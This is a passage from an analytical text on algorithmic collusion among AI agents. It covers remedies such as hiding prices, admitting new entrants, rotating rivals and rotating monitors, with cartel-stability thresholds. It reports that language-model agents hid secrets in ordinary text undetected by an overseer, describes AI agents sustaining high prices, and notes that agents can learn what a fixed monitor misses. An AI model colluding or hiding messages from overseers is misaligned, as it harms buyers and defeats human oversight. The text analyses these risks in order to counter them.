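These measures don't change the profits from any combination of outputs, but they delay or prevent punishment. If cheating in the duopoly goes unnoticed for ten rounds, the threat of permanent competition sustains the full cartel only if the discount factor is at least 0.94, compared with 0.53 when the firms notice immediately.

Hiding one source of information may not be enough. In this market, a firm that knows the price and its own output can work out its rival's output by subtraction. The regulator would also have to hide the price, or demand would have to vary enough to obscure the cause of a price change. Blocking messages may not be enough either, since Idowu and colleagues cite experiments in which language-model agents hid secrets in ordinary text and an overseer could not detect them.

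Restricting information can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Idowu and colleagues point out that transparency makes collusion easier but helps fight corruption. Buyers need prices to compare sellers, and agents on the cluster need usage records to notice an overrun. In the game where an agent can give up some of its payoff to warn a partner, closing the message board would make queries useless, so both agents would stay local and get 0.35 each instead of 0.55.

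### Entry and turnover

New competitors can also disrupt an agreement. Idowu and colleagues describe the French mobile market, where three operators had avoided offering low-cost plans that would compete with their more expensive ones. After a fourth operator, Free Mobile, entered in 2012, all three launched cheaper brands to protect their market share. Requiring a platform to admit new sellers would add players without changing what the existing ones earn from a given set of prices. Subsidising the new sellers, however, would be an external incentive.

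Another option is to change which agents meet. Suppose after each round, every firm gets a new rival with probability m, and the new rival knows nothing about the past. A firm that cheats then escapes further punishment when its rival changes, so δ(1 − m) replaces δ in the conditions for a stable cartel. At δ = 0.95, the threat of permanent competition fails to hold the full cartel together once m exceeds 44%. The harsher threat of flooding the market for one round fails only once m exceeds 87%.

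The same measure would damage useful cooperation at a lower rate of turnover. If the agents on the cluster meet repeatedly, the threat of permanent defection sustains mutual cooperation when δ(1 − m) is at least one half. At δ = 0.95, this fails once m exceeds 47%, and the agents have no harsher threat to use instead. Turnover between 47% and 87% would therefore end cooperation on the cluster but still let the firms maintain their cartel.

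Turnover may also have less effect among AI agents than among people. Idowu and colleagues note that developers can copy, modify or restart an agent at almost no cost. A fresh copy has no memory of earlier rounds, but it may have the same tendency to keep prices high, and it may receive its predecessor's records. Replacing an agent with a different model is a bigger change, but experiments with mixed groups of models did not find reliably lower prices.

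Human institutions also rotate their overseers regularly. Idowu and colleagues report that agencies do this because regulators who work with the same industry for years can start to adopt its point of view. The equivalent for AI would be periodically changing the system that monitors the agents, which would give them less opportunity to learn what it misses. This doesn't interfere with the agents' cooperation, but it prevents harm only if the overseer can act on what it finds.
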